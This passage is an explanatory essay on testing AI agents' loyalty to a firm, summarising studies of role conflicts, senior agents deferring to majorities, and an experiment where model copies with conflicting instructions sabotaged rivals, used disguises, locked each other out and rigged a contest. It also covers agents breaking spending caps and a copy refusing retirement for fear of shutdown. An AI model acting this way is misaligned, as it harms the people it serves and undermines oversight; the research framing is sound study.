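If the managers announce the change in a message, they should also remove the old target from the buyer's prompt. Otherwise they may learn only which instruction the buyer puts first. When Menon and colleagues gave models standing instructions and a first user message that set opposite goals, two GPT models followed the standing instructions every time, but several others usually followed the message. The managers should also say what to do about orders already placed. In the investment simulation, some models bought the right new shares but kept the old ones, and one of them did much better once its instructions made clear that the budget included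 shares it already held.

Finally, the managers can offer to abolish the job. They tell the buyer that a simple program can do the purchasing equally well, that the firm would save 50, and that the copy would move to planning. A copy that serves the firm should agree, so a refusal may mean that it values being the buyer, apart from any interest in low costs. Without the promise of another job, the copy may refuse because it expects the managers to shut it down. Accepting the offer doesn't rule out a preference for low costs, since the program would keep costs just as low.

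### When an inspector should get in the way

An inspector that is loyal to the firm can look uncooperative. Holding a batch delays the buyer's work, annoys the sales department and makes the inspector's own figures look better, but the firm may employ the inspector to do exactly this. If the chance of a fault is 0.4, shipping the doubtful batch would lose the firm money on average, so a loyal inspector blocks it even if the others complain.

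The same batch can't show whether the inspector favours its own target. Suppose the inspector has a role weight of 0.2, so it counts the loss of 30 from a faulty batch as 36. Shipping is then worth 10(1 − p) − 36p, or 10 − 46p, and the inspector starts holding batches when p passes about 0.22 instead of 0.25. Its choice differs from a loyal inspector's only when p is between those two values.

Some firms would also tell an inspector to hold every batch with a failed sample and ignore arguments for an exception, because they expect those arguments to be persuasive and sometimes wrong. An inspector that follows this rule may lose the firm money on one batch but still benefit the firm over a year. The managers should test its loyalty with a decision that the rule doesn't cover.

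An inspector that always agrees with its colleagues is itself a danger. In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, someone wrongly blamed an outside supplier for a system failure, and a reviewer had to write the official assessment. Reviewers repeated the claim in 1.7% of assessments when it came from an intern and in 20% when it came from a vice-president with power over them. They also opened fewer records before deciding when the vice-president made the claim.

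Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested this kind of duty in agents that judge the work of people or other agents. Eight models took the senior roles in 12,392 simulated episodes of academic peer review, US Supreme Court cases and UK parliamentary inquiries. The researchers wrote the subordinates' material in advance so that they could change one feature and see whether the senior agent responded properly.

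The agents were much better at checking facts than at judging arguments. When a lawyer's argument misstated the case's history and the record contained the truth, only 2.9% of rulings adopted the error. But when three vague reviews opposed the paper's real outcome and one specific review supported it, models followed the vague majority in 20% to 71% of decisions. In the parliamentary task, they left out both of the limitations the witness had stated, such as a small sample, for 20% to 65% of the witness claims they cited.

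An agent that follows the majority may agree with it, so following isn't always a failure of duty. Xie and colleagues therefore also had the models decide from the paper alone. The models reached the majority's conclusion 31% of the time that way and 48% of the time with the reviews, so the reviews added 17 percentage points on average.

Giving the final decision-maker a short list of duties, which were to judge independently and to overrule a recommendation that merely counted votes, reduced the 48% to 28%. The share of claims that lost their limitations fell from 47% to 33%. These changes suggest that the agents had partly misunderstood or neglected the job, and the experiment gave them no rival target. With the list, however, the models agreed with the majority less often even when its reviews were specific and pointed to the paper's real outcome (91% of decisions instead of 99%).

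The parliamentary figures are uncertain, because three human annotators who checked a sample put the loss at between 14% and 85% of the cited claims. The experiment also has no comparison without a hierarchy, so it can't show that seniority caused the failures. The invented firm's managers should state the inspector's duties before testing its loyalty. Otherwise they may blame its aims for a failure that one paragraph in the prompt would have prevented.

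### Roles against ethics

*RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of conflicts between a role and other values, with 23,871 dilemmas that GPT-4o wrote for about 8,000 characters. Each dilemma sets a value from the character's role, such as profit, against an ethical or legal one. In one, a trade compliance officer has to decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment.

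Seventeen models played the characters, chose between two options and explained their choices. Another model sorted the answers into four groups, according to whether the choice favoured the role's values or ethics and whether the explanation weighed both. The share of choices that favoured the role ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1, and exceeded half in only five models. Most models therefore usually chose ethics over the role's values when the two conflicted, even though their prompts told them to play the role.

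This is reassuring for anyone who fears that any copy with a buyer's prompt will adopt a buyer's values. But it provides little evidence about the role weight in the firm, because Lai and colleagues didn't make the role conflict with a team's goal. Training gives models strong habits about honesty and harm, but it may not give them comparable habits about warehouse budgets. A copy that would never falsify a safety record could still push 120 of costs onto another department to save 100, since nobody would call that immoral.

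The dilemmas also don't vary the stakes in measured steps, so they don't show the point at which a model switches. In nearly a third of the groups of dilemmas, at least one of four human annotators thought the conflict was less than strong, and a fifth person decided whether to keep those groups. A model's choice can also depend on its training as well as its role. When Lai and colleagues trained two small models on answers that favoured the role, the models' later choices shifted toward the role.

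### Three copies with incompatible instructions

Anthropic set three copies of one model directly against each other by giving them the job of rewriting the same server software, each in a different programming language. Each copy had its own machine, and the software ran on a fourth machine. The copies didn't know about each other at the start. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

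With every model, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals', sometimes using disguises and increasingly aggressive methods. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. A conflict ended by force if one copy locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. Conflicts that never settled made up the fourth group.

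Outcomes differed greatly between models. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the copies realized that the others had conflicting instructions, apologized, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in. Some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 reached a truce only after one copy had won by force and the copies had reversed the result.

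The experiment shows that copies with the same weights can fight each other. Anthropic assigned them incompatible aims, so the experiment doesn't show that copies come to want different things on their own. Nobody had given the copies a collective goal, so they didn't betray one. Each may simply have been serving its user while believing that intruders were damaging the work.

Several Mythos 5 runs also show why a test of loyalty has to specify which group the copies should be loyal to. The copies agreed to hold a performance contest between their languages. The losers kept that agreement by handing the software over to the copy working in Rust, but in doing so they abandoned their users' instructions. The Rust copy had privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language, so even its cooperation served its assigned aim.

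A tester could use the experiment to test loyalty by telling all three copies that they work for one owner, who wants working software and has only a mild preference among the languages. The tester would also tell them how much the owner loses with each further hour of conflict. If the copies stopped fighting as soon as they learned this, that would suggest they had fought because they lacked the information. If one of them continued even though the owner's loss far exceeded any benefit from its language, that would be evidence that it valued its assignment more than the owner's goal.

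### Choices on paper and choices at work

The results of these experiments seem to conflict. In the dilemmas of Lai and colleagues, most models usually put ethics before their role, but in the other experiments, service agents broke a spending cap and copies sabotaged each other. The experiments used different models, which may explain some of the contrast. The tasks also differed in ways that could produce it.

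A written dilemma presents both sides of the conflict and asks for a decision. An agent at work has to notice the conflict while it deals with a customer or repairs a program, and it may see each payment or repair as a normal part of the job. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, being able to recognize a violation wasn't enough to prevent it. When they asked the models to judge their own runs afterwards, seven of the 11 models that had broken rules described at least 82% of their violations as unethical.

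A copy may therefore have one role weight when it answers a question and another when it does its job. If the buyer declines every cost above 100 in an interview but accepts costs up to 120 while processing orders, the firm should plan for 120. The managers can find the 120 figure by placing the night-delivery offer among a week's ordinary quotes in a duplicate of the firm's systems, with the warehouse's costs in the same file. They should also test the copy without a role this way. If that copy also accepts 120, the pressure of the work has made it careless about the warehouse, and the buyer's role weight at work is zero.
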